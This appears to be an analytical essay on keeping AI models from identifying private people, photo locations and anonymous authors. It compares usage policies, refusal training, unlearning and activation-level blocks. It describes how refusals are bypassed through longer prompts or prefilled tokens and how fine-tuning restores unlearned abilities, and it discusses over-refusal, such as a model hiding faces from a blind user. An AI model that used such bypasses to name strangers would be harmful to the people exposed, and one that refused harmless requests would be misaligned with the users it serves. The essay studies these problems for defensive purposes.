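OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by collecting or distributing their private or sensitive information without authorisation. They specifically ban facial recognition databases built without the subjects' consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. They have no specific rule on working out where a photo was taken or who wrote a text, so the general privacy ban would have to cover both. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*,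 as revised in December 2024, is also general. It bars users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and from using biometrics without legally required consent.

Supporters of the approach emphasise that these documents can be revised. An older version of Anthropic's rules dealt with covert tracking in a list of extra prohibitions for businesses, which covered gathering information on people in order to "track, target or report on their identity". The present ban applies to every user and mentions anonymous activity. In *Usage policy update*, an earlier revision, Anthropic admitted that exceptions in its rules on law enforcement had sometimes made it hard to understand which uses were permitted. It rewrote those rules without changing what they allowed. Anyone who reads a rule can see a flaw in its wording, while an error in a filter that removes names from billions of captions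 might go unnoticed for years.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly defends publishing its rules, arguing that people need to know how a model is supposed to treat them before they can object, and that a public text gives them "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". The rules have to balance privacy against other aims. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* rules out detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy, but it also endorses the freedom to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Either principle could apply to a question about who wrote an anonymous political pamphlet.

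Developers can also vary the rules by customer. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, and it reviews national security and law enforcement uses before allowing them. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Whether this is an advantage depends on whom one fears. A journalist's source may worry more about a government agency than about a private stalker. An agency can negotiate for access to an ability the model still has, but if the developer had removed it, the agency would have to get it elsewhere.

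### How often models refuse

Usage policies bind the user, and a model enforces them only as far as it has been trained to. Training had done very little to make models refuse in the authorship test by Desai and colleagues. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, each on under 2% of documents, counting both written refusals and blocks by the provider. Fable 5.2 named nobody on 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 on 6.0%, but many of those replies called the author anonymous, mostly for lack of evidence. Of the 162 written replies in which Fable 5.2 refused or called the author anonymous, only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

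The instruction to answer even when unsure may have discouraged refusals. How the model was accessed made a larger difference. Fable 5.2 left 323 Reddit comments unanswered through Claude Code but only 14 through the API, where the provider blocked three and the model declined the other 11.

To investigate the gap, the researchers ran Fable 5.2 on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, deliberately including extra writers the model knew well in both samples. They used the long prompt from the main test and a short one that only asked who had written the text. The table shows how many of the 500 texts in each sample got each response.

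| Texts and prompt | Route | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused | Could not identify the author | Blocked or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, short | API | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 | 16 |
| Reviews, short | Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 | 13 |
| Reviews, long | API | 442 | 134 | 14 | 28 | 16 |
| Reviews, long | Claude Code | 184 | 97 | 268 | 32 | 16 |
| Reddit, short | API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 | 1 |
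| Reddit, short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 | 0 |
| Reddit, long | API | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Reddit, long | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 | 1 |

With the short prompt, correct identifications of Reddit users fell from 157 through the API to 22 through Claude Code, a drop of 86%. For reviews, the drop was 63%. These drops are encouraging for supporters of refusals because the same model, given the same question, withheld most of the identifications it could make. Desai and colleagues cite the gap as proof that developers could already make their models refuse more often.

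The protection was weak, though. The long prompt brought correct answers on Reddit back up to 145 through Claude Code, not far below the 181 through the API. That prompt only asked for evidence and reasoning along with the name. It used no trick or false story and wasn't written to defeat refusals.

Refusing also made the remaining answers more accurate. With the long prompt on Reddit, Fable 5.2 named 189 fewer people through Claude Code than through the API, with 153 fewer wrong names and 36 fewer correct ones. The share of its names that were correct rose from 38% to 50% on Reddit and from 30% to 53% on reviews.

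The model's stated reasons fit this pattern. The researchers had Opus 5.5 label the reasons given in each refusal, and a refusal could have more than one. Of the 199 refusals on Reddit comments with the long prompt in Claude Code, 185 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person, 42 mentioned privacy and 19 mentioned anonymity. Worrying about false accusations is reasonable, but it does little to protect a writer whom the model would name correctly. If the stated reasons are what cause the refusals, which is uncertain, refusals could become rarer as models become more accurate.

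Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know why the model's behavior depends so much on the route people use to reach it. For this comparison, the researchers replaced Claude Code's system prompt with their own, turned off its tools and removed the account holder's email address. Someone who had read every published rule would not have predicted the difference. The approach therefore needs more than legible rules, because the model's behavior has to match them wherever people use it.

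Low refusal rates for requests to identify authors probably reflect the companies' priorities more than a limit of refusal training. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos. The refusals in the *MMPB* test suggest that developers were still training models this way in 2025. Developers have treated identifying strangers from photos as a hazard for years, but they don't yet seem to treat identifying them from their writing the same way.

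### Refusing too much

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. Blind people met this problem early. In July 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who used an early version of GPT-4 with vision in the app Be My Eyes. He valued its descriptions of people until the app stopped giving him information about faces, with a notice that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. The safeguard withheld descriptions of people's expressions along with their names, although an expression does not reveal who someone is.

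OpenAI has since moved away from such broad bans in at least one area, image generation. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by an OpenAI employee who works on model behavior, describes a shift "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach". It shows a change in attitude, but not a tested method for handling identification. With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI also began training models towards what it calls safe completions, in which the model tries to give as much help as the policy allows instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

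The best data on reducing over-refusal come from work on weapons. In 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, mainly to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow and block. An early version blocked far too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed a small fraction of the computing power.

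Classifiers for identification requests probably could not match those figures. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a classifier can learn a lot from the wording of a request. But a stalker may use the same words as the hiker's rescuer. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests to place a photo comes from someone who means harm, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocked requests would be harmless. Even a 1% error rate is optimistic when both groups send the same photo with the same question.

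Even counting over-refusals requires deciding which answers are harmful. The journal reviews in the Claude Code comparison were public and signed, and the researchers had removed the names only for the test. Anyone could have found the reviewer by looking up the original, so a strict grader might count all 268 refusals on the long prompt as mistakes. But the model could not detect that the reviews were public, and a confidential review would have looked much the same. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was the username already shown beside the comment, and a username reveals less than a legal name. A developer who wants the model to protect anonymous reviewers has to accept that it will also refuse some requests to identify reviewers who signed their reviews.

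For places, a developer can limit how precise the model's answers are instead of having it refuse outright. A model might name the region where someone took a garden photo but not the street, while giving full detail for landmarks or to users the company has checked. This would preserve much of the help for a person sorting old family pictures and withhold most of what a stalker needs. It would fail to protect someone hiding in a small town, because the region alone may be enough to find them. Such compromises are harder with names, although a model could discuss an anonymous writer's period, dialect or likely profession without naming the writer.

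## The case for unlearning after training

A model trained to refuse to name a stranger can still have the ability to name her. Supporters of unlearning think that anyone who finds a wording or method that the refusal training missed will get the name, so they want developers to change the weights so that the model can't produce it. The researcher Bruce W. Lee explains the appeal in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay on his own experiments. If a model lacks a capability, he writes, "there's nothing to be elicited".

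Refusals do prove easy to bypass in some tests. In Claude Code, a longer prompt got Fable 5.2 to give most of the Reddit usernames it had withheld. *Beyond Output Suppression* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to withhold made-up names, addresses and phone numbers printed next to pictures of faces. Most of the models leaked little after this training. But when the researchers fixed the first few tokens of the reply to match what the model would have written before the training, almost every training method stopped protecting the details. The task is a stand-in for identification, since reading a printed name is different from recognising a face, but the result suggests that this kind of training makes a safe answer more likely without making the private one much less likely.

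Unlearning also suits abilities that become known only after a model's release, such as o3's skill at working out where photos were taken. To prevent such an ability by filtering the training data, a developer has to foresee it before pretraining or repeat pretraining. With unlearning, the developer can start from the finished model and use examples of what it did in tests, and a few examples can be enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, needed labels for less than 0.01% of their pretraining data.

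Unlearning could also help developers comply with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. No company can afford to pretrain a large model again for each request. Much of the research on unlearning identities starts from such requests, so it deals with removing information about particular people. A developer worried about stalkers would instead want a model that cannot name any private person.

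### How the training objectives work

Each method needs a forget set, such as photos paired with the question "Who is this?" and the correct names. Nearly all also use a retain set of material that the model should handle as before.

A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes methods based on gradient ascent as the most direct and widely used. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimises

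L = log π(y|x),

averaged over the forget set, where x is the photo and question, y is the name, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the name. Suppose that this probability starts at 0.8. Cutting it to 0.08 lowers L by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. The formula has no floor, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the name, and other abilities suffer. Developers therefore often add the ordinary loss on the retain set, which turns the method into gradient difference:

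L = log π(y|x) − λ log π(y′|x′).

Here x′ and y′ come from the retain set, and λ sets how much they count.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, slows down as the name becomes less likely. It takes the loss for direct preference optimisation, drops the preferred reply and keeps the rejected one:

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] ).

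Here π₀ and σ mean the same as in the original loss, and r is the ratio π/π₀. NPO pushes the name's probability down 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.5, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the name is a hundred times less likely, and 0.02 once it is ten thousand times less likely. The NPO loss also can't fall below zero. Cao and colleagues nevertheless group NPO with gradient ascent as a method that can ruin a model's output.

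Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations instead of answers. It comes from a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, who published it along with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The developer picks a layer of the network, draws a random direction u, and minimises

L = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖².

In this formula h is the activation in the model under training and h₀ the activation in the original. The constant c sets the length of the random target, and α sets the weight of the retain set. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, with the target c·u at (3, 4). A photo from the forget set that produces (1, 2) adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the loss, so training pulls its activation towards the target, which carries no information about the person. A photo from the retain set whose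 activation has moved from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1) adds only 0.01, or 1 if α is 100. The later layers then receive a meaningless signal for the first photo and a nearly unchanged one for the second.

### Tests with planted identities

Researchers can't easily look up what a model knows about private people, so most benchmarks start by teaching it the information. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each of 400 computer-generated faces a name, an address, a health record and a criminal history. They fine-tuned two models on 8,000 questions and answers about these people, then tried to make the models forget 20 of the identities. The models were still supposed to describe the 20 faces, since anyone who uploads a photo can already see what the face looks like.

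On Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, using gradient ascent to remove 20 people left the model almost unable to answer questions well about the 380 people it should have remembered. Its answers scored 0.5 out of 100 for quality, compared with 80.2 for a model that had never learned the 20. Gradient difference scored 23.7. Training the model to reply with phrases such as "I cannot answer that" scored 42.5, and the model gave away almost none of the private details, which supports the case for refusals. Supporters of unlearning can point to a statistical test that found more leftover knowledge in the refusing model, which scored 42.3, compared with 15.3 after gradient ascent and 12.2 for the model that had never learned the 20 people.

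Ma and colleagues also considered a company that has a person's details but not the exact training examples. They had GPT-4o write descriptions from the details and used these as the forget set for the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi. The leftover-knowledge score was 50.1, compared with 13.0 when they used the original questions and answers. This is discouraging for private people whose photos and names are scattered across billions of web pages, because a developer would rarely know which pages the model learned from.

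In MLLMU-Bench, one of the tests used in *AIM* (2026), models learn the portraits and biographies of 500 invented people and must then forget 25, 50 or 75 of them. An example in *MMUnlearner* (2025) shows what selective forgetting could look like. After unlearning, the model called an invented architect a marine biologist when asked about her photo, but still gave the right birth year when the question used her name. With gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and a fourth older method, the model could still recognise the architect from her photo but got her birth year wrong.

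Unlearning removes a model's knowledge of facts about a person more easily than its ability to identify that person. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught six models about 60 invented people, using 24 images of each person, and then tested seven families of unlearning methods. MMUnlearner was the best at separating the five people to be forgotten from the rest. On Qwen3-VL-4B, its language-only version cut correct answers to direct questions about the five from 98.6% to 44.8%, while correct answers about the others stayed at 93.7%. But when the researchers gave the model an attribute, a record or a photo and asked whose it was, its success rate fell only from 70% to 49%, which was still above the 21% it had scored before learning about any of these people.

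The larger Qwen3-VL-8B forgot more. It named the five people only 20% of the time, close to its starting level of 14%, but it also lost about a third of its answers about people it should have remembered. Sun and colleagues also looked at facts that this model had originally recalled in both directions, from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After unlearning, it could still name the person from the attribute 60% of the time, although it could state the person's attribute only 4% of the time. Identifying someone means going from a clue to a name, so testing only for facts about named people can badly overstate the protection.

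The researchers also report that unlearning sometimes made it easier to link two records of the same person. This finding is weaker than it looks because the test contained only true matches, so a model that has become more likely to answer yes will score higher, and because on the smallest model the scores rose for remembered people too.

### Real people and landmarks

Knowledge planted by recent fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove, because a developer can undo the fine-tuning by going back to the earlier weights. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces with planted ones and real landmarks with invented ones. Under NPO, accuracy on the planted knowledge collapsed in the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real knowledge fell much more slowly. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting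 something learned in pretraining always damages some other knowledge, and the main term of the minimum damage grows with the square of the amount forgotten.

The benchmark covers 139 real concepts, including people and landmarks, and tests each method on photos that were not used for unlearning. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on classification questions, averaged over faces, landmarks, cars and fruit. SCRUB trains a model to diverge from the original model's outputs on the forget set and to match them on the retain set. "I don't know" training is a simple form of refusal training.

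| Method | To forget, from photos | To forget, from text | To keep, from photos | To keep, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| Gradient difference | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| NPO | 68.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| "I don't know" training | 65.2 | 86.4 | 53.8 | 90.4 |

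Gradient ascent and NPO damaged recognition from photos and answers to text questions about equally. RMU nearly eliminated the recognition but left the answers almost intact. For faces this is close to ideal, because a user could still ask about a senator by name but could not use the model to identify someone they had photographed. It is the most encouraging result for using unlearning to limit identification. However, the result for faces may be worse than the averages, which also don't show whether further training would restore the recognition.

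The results also depend on how each method is tuned. On the older LLaVA-1.5, RMU clearly beat another method at one learning rate (the size of each training step) but clearly lost to it at a rate five times higher. Chew and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings for each method separately.

A developer who wants to protect faces has to use photos as well as text for unlearning. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about 250 real people, landmarks and other subjects, once with the subject's name and once with a photo instead. Unlearning from text alone carried over poorly to the questions with photos, while unlearning from photos and text together also worked on the text questions. The questions were about facts such as a singer's birthplace, so they tested which facts a model could retrieve from a photo,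 and only indirectly whether it could name the subject.

### Places and authors

No one appears to have published an attempt to make a model unlearn how to geolocate photos or identify authors. *GeoCloak* (2026), which proposes altering photos before people share them, lists only two kinds of defence within the service that runs the model: moderating its output and prompting it to refuse. The two benchmarks of real knowledge come closest because they include landmarks, but a model needs only recall to recognise a landmark. It has to infer the location of an ordinary street, and no short list of forget-set photos contains everything it uses to do that.

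For authorship, the nearest experiment concerns imitation. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning stops models from producing text too similar to works they had trained on. Similarity fell substantially, but some outputs still counted as "near-identical" on individual features such as characters. A model might stop imitating a writer but still recognise her, or the other way round. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does address identification, but its defence rewrites the text rather than changing the model.

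To try unlearning, a developer could use texts whose authors the model names correctly, paired with those names, as the forget set. The retain set might contain questions about the same writers' published work and requests for help with style. The important test would be on writers outside the forget set. If the forgetting spread to them, a few thousand examples might weaken the model's ability to identify authors in general. If it didn't, the developer would have to collect texts and identities for everyone it wanted to protect, which would be a serious privacy risk.

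### Wrong names, gibberish and refusals

A model that has unlearned a person's name still has to give some answer when asked who they are. In one example from *PEBench* (2025), a model that had correctly identified an invented woman as Wanjiku Njoroge called her Isabella Mutua after unlearning, and the benchmark counts this as a success. With real photos, the wrong name might belong to somebody, who could then face a stranger's anger or a false accusation. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) found that existing methods left models giving broken, invented or needlessly evasive answers. Its alternative method trains the model to give a useful description of what is visible in the photo without revealing who the person is.

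In *Distinguishable Deletion* (ICML 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues proposed a way to combine erasure with refusal. They argue that methods such as gradient ascent lower the probability of particular words but don't control where that probability goes, so the model may produce gibberish or another falsehood. The conference's summary describes the goal as an "unknown" state, in which the model has no preferred next word. The software can then detect this state and give a polite refusal.

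To detect it, the researchers use a quantity called free energy:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_v/T).

Here z_v is the raw score that the model gives to token v before it converts the scores into probabilities, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a constant. If the vocabulary has three tokens and T is 1, scores of 10, 2 and 1, which strongly favour one token, give an energy of about −10. Three scores of 1 give about −2.1. Training raises the energy above one threshold for the forget set and holds it below another for the retain set. Yang and colleagues derive both thresholds from the original model's scores. When the finished model answers a question, the software averages the highest energies in the answer and substitutes a refusal if the average is too high.

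The researchers tested their method on TOFU, a set of questions about the lives of made-up authors, which is a stand-in and doesn't test whether a model can recognise anyone's prose. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the method scored 9.6 for erasure and 8.7 for the quality of its language, while RMU scored 6.9 and 0.3. The new method's score for retained knowledge was 7.4, almost the same as before unlearning. It also flagged every forget-set question, even with prompts designed to get around the safeguard. Under the same attack, the share flagged by a simpler method that relied on examples in the prompt fell from 78% to 31%, although a separate filter still caught 96%. On WMDP, the new method cut biology accuracy from 65% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge also fell from 59% to 53%.

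Energy is an imperfect sign of ignorance. Subtracting 8 from each of the scores 10, 2 and 1 raises the energy from −10 to −2 without changing any probability, so a model could in principle pass the energy test and still give the same answer. The erasure scores on TOFU, which depend on the answers themselves, suggest that this did not happen there. The refusal step is also separate software, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out, and the erasure would then be the only protection.

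### Relearning and distillation

The strongest objection to unlearning is that the ability often returns after a little fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues report that their method lost little of its effect in a relearning test, but on TOFU the model had learned the knowledge through fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested abilities learned in pretraining, and their results are much less reassuring.

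Researchers pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove, and a second model on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Ordinary unlearning methods lack such a good target to imitate, because developers do not normally have a copy of the model that never learned the ability. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Although the models behaved almost as if they had never learned these abilities, something left in their weights made relearning easy.

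A third model started from random weights and learned only to match the outputs of the English-only model, a process called distillation. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers next tried a more practical version. They applied gradient difference, RMU or a method that flattens the model's predictions to the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a new model with random weights. The new models resisted relearning far better than the ones that had only gone through unlearning, and some came close to a model pretrained on filtered data. The attack was severe, with 500 training steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean. The researchers tried ten learning rates and always reported the result for the one that worked best for the attacker.

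Distillation works less well if the unlearning before it was poor. On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and cut accuracy on the permitted ones to 62%. The flattening method left 1.3% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 80% on the permitted ones. The model distilled from the RMU version was also easier to retrain.

Distilling into a completely new model costs a great deal of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old one. They call this method UNDO. It sets the starting weights to

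θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ are the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, α controls the damage and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that meets a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.212. Distillation then repairs the model's useful abilities. More damage made relearning harder and repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of pretraining again on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing power. Getting halfway there took about 30%.

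These costs remove much of unlearning's original appeal, which was avoiding another pretraining run. They matter less to a company that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since it could apply unlearning to the large model first. For photos, it would probably also have to replace the image network, because if the new model inherited a network like CLIP, a little training might be enough to reconnect faces to names.

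The results on a more realistic target are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, to remove the weapons knowledge that WMDP tests. The model resisted relearning better, but its score on general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect that they didn't distill for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google used for pretraining.

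In his later essay, Lee draws a broader conclusion than the paper does. He argues that neural networks "don't organize themselves by capability". They learn whatever helps prediction, and the same weights support many abilities, so there is no separate module to remove. Fine-tuning can hide an ability by breaking the path from question to answer, but the underlying structure remains, and more fine-tuning can reconnect it. Lee suspects that no method that uses little compute will withstand a determined attacker who has the weights. He thinks a developer has to avoid teaching the ability or damage the model enough to destroy the structure, and even heavy damage isn't guaranteed to work. He accepts that hiding an ability may be enough against weaker threats.

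His evidence comes mostly from small models and from abilities that took up a large share of their training data. The link between a private person's face and her name is much narrower than knowledge of Korean, so it may depend on less of the network and be easier to remove. But when Sun and colleagues pruned the neurons most associated with the people to be forgotten, their models' knowledge barely changed, which suggests that even planted identities spread through the network.

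Relearning a face does not necessarily show that the model had retained it. If the results of Hintersdorf and colleagues carry over to larger models, an attacker who knows a woman's name and has about ten photos of her can probably teach a model to recognise her, even if it never knew her before. A more useful relearning test would fine-tune the treated model on some of the people it had forgotten and check whether it could then name the others. If it could, a stalker could restore the model's ability to name private people using only photos of celebrities.

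## The case for intervening on internal representations

Retraining a model to name private people requires access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withhold both. It also controls every step of the computation, so it can change the model's activations while the model is preparing an answer. Supporters of representation-level interventions want developers to do this. They argue that if the model has to compute "this is Kelsey Piper" or "this street is in Lisbon" before it can reply, and engineers can recognise that computation, then one block covers every way users might phrase a request.

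Such a block can be separate from the weights, so a developer could leave it on for the public and turn it off for a search-and-rescue service that uses the same model. But the developer could also turn it on without telling anyone.

The approach also doesn't depend on what a model writes down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement about Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) warns that models may now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Software that reads only the text might detect no sign of a name until the model gives it.

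### Removing a direction

An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. To find a direction for "Piper wrote this", an engineer could run the model on texts by Piper and by other people, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction v. The software then replaces each activation h with

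h′ = h − (h·v)v,

where the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. With two dimensions, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (2, 1). Then h·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the software subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. An activation of (4, −3) had no such component to begin with, so it stays as it was.

Projecting out the direction v guarantees only that the next layer's input has no component along v. Later layers may rebuild the concept from other directions or other tokens, so engineers often project at several layers.

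The method can be selective. In *LangFIR* (2026), researchers removed two directions for a chosen language from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's loss rose mainly on text in that language, whether it was Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese. Language is a stand-in for identification here, and the result may not carry over to recognizing authors, because the signs of a particular writer may be faint and scattered, while a language is evident in every sentence.

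A writer's style doesn't seem to have a single direction either. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite a writer's text with changes such as the opposite tone or structure, and measured how the activations changed for each aspect of style. The resulting directions shared a component but conflicted in other respects, and those differences also carried information about the writer's style. A developer who removed only the shared component would probably leave plenty of information that could identify the writer. The researchers were trying to imitate writers, using models with 3 and 4 billion weights, so they didn't test whether removing these directions would stop a model from recognising anyone.

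Researchers may also be able to read a direction that the model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied a simpler authorship question, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Shifting activations along the direction that separates the two kinds of text changed the model's answers more than comparison shifts did in six of 17 test conditions. In all six, the change went the wrong way, so that a push towards "AI" made the model answer "human" more often. These results are weak evidence, since none would survive a statistical correction for running 17 tests. Still, a developer who blocks a readable direction has to check that the model stops naming people, because the model may have been using something else.

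### Making an attribute unreadable

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no question such as "Did Piper write this?", removing the difference between the two groups' averages is enough to meet this condition. A linear classifier scores an activation by a weighted sum, so its average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation. For the usual convex loss functions, the average loss over a group can't be lower than the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average activation, the classifier therefore can't beat one that gives every activation the same score.

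The paper also gives the smallest edit that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here x is the activation and μ is its average over all inputs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simple projection is a special case of this formula for activations that already average zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so simple projection tends to disturb them more than necessary.

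Non-linear traces of identity can survive erasure. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the activation is 3 for a quarter of the photos of one man, −1 for the rest of his photos and 0 for everyone else's. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds. But squaring the number gives 9 or 1 for him and 0 for the others, which separates them perfectly, and the later layers of a network can compute such non-linear functions. Even ranking the photos by the number, lowest first, would put a photo of him ahead of someone else's 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about rankings. It also distinguishes erasure over all inputs from erasure within each category. The averages for Piper's writing and other people's may match overall but differ for film reviews, and a classifier applied only to reviews could use that difference.

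Location looks like a promising target for erasure, because Locatelli and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from activations with a linear formula. Erasing both coordinates would mean removing at most two directions from the activations. On similar photos, no linear formula could then predict the coordinates more accurately than always guessing the average. The model might still represent "Lisbon" in some other way, and nobody appears to have tried this erasure on a model that locates photos.

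People are harder to erase because there are so many of them. Erasing one person removes at most one direction from the model's activations, but erasing each additional person can remove another. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so erasing a few thousand people could in principle leave no information in them. A developer could instead try to erase a broader signal, such as whether the model recognises anyone at all, but the guarantee would then not cover individual names.

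### Switching off features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more readable form. It computes

z = TopK(E(a − b)), a′ = Dz + b,

where a is the activation, b is a learned offset, and E and D are learned matrices. E expands the activation into a much longer list, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and D rebuilds an approximation, a′. Because few entries are active at once, each often corresponds to something a person can name, and researchers call these entries features. An engineer can set chosen features to zero before the network rebuilds the activation.

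*PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to stop models from revealing email addresses. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on emails from the energy company Enron and gave it 13,200 prompts asking for the addresses of 3,300 people. It revealed the right address 5.15% of the time. When they switched off the 2,000 of its 65,536 features that were most active on email addresses, the rate fell to 0.01%. The model's average score on three sets of general questions fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%. Switching off 2,000 of the numbers in the original activation reduced leaks equally well, but lowered the score to 55.4%. The researchers got similar results with Llama-2-7B.

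Recalling a memorised email address is only a proxy for recognising a person. The researchers also chose features that respond to email addresses in general, so the edited model may have become worse at writing any email address, including one the user had just supplied. Questions about science and everyday reasoning would not detect this.

An earlier test on hazardous biology was less encouraging. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that setting features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Changing several features at once removed more topics but had side effects at least as large as RMU's. More recent versions apply the change selectively, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) credits one of them with precise unlearning and little damage to other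 knowledge.

Unlike linear erasure, switching off features has no mathematical guarantee. The rebuilt activation is approximate, and a feature that researchers label "email address" may have other functions or cover only some addresses. No one appears to have published a test of whether switching off features stops a model from naming faces, street scenes or the writers of unsigned texts.

### Training activations away from their old direction

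Circuit breakers build the block into the weights. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the method for harmful answers, such as instructions for making drugs or bombs. In simplified form, training minimises

L = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖.

As in the RMU loss, h and h₀ are the new and original activations, and the second term protects other abilities. Here x is harmful text. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), training can stop once the new one is (4, −3), because 3×4 − 4×3 = 0 and so the cosine is 0. RMU instead pulls the activation towards a fixed random target.

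A developer would apply circuit breakers to identification by training the model on examples in which it names a stranger. These examples include the answers as well as the requests, so the block can take effect after the model has begun to comply, however the request was worded. But the training only ensures that the model's internal representations change direction on text like the examples. The information may still be in the model, and the block is harder to switch off for an approved customer than separate software would be.

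When the researchers left refusals out of the text to be preserved, circuit breakers became more robust but the model became less capable. Schwinn (2024) later concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original claims of robustness may be overstated. No published test appears to have used circuit breakers to stop a model from identifying people, places or authors.

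### Limiting how precisely a model locates photos

The best evidence on identification itself comes from *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,198 photos that people had sorted into three levels by how much a model should reveal about the location: the continent at most, the country or city, or the precise place. A photo of a private home might belong at the first level and one of a famous monument at the third.

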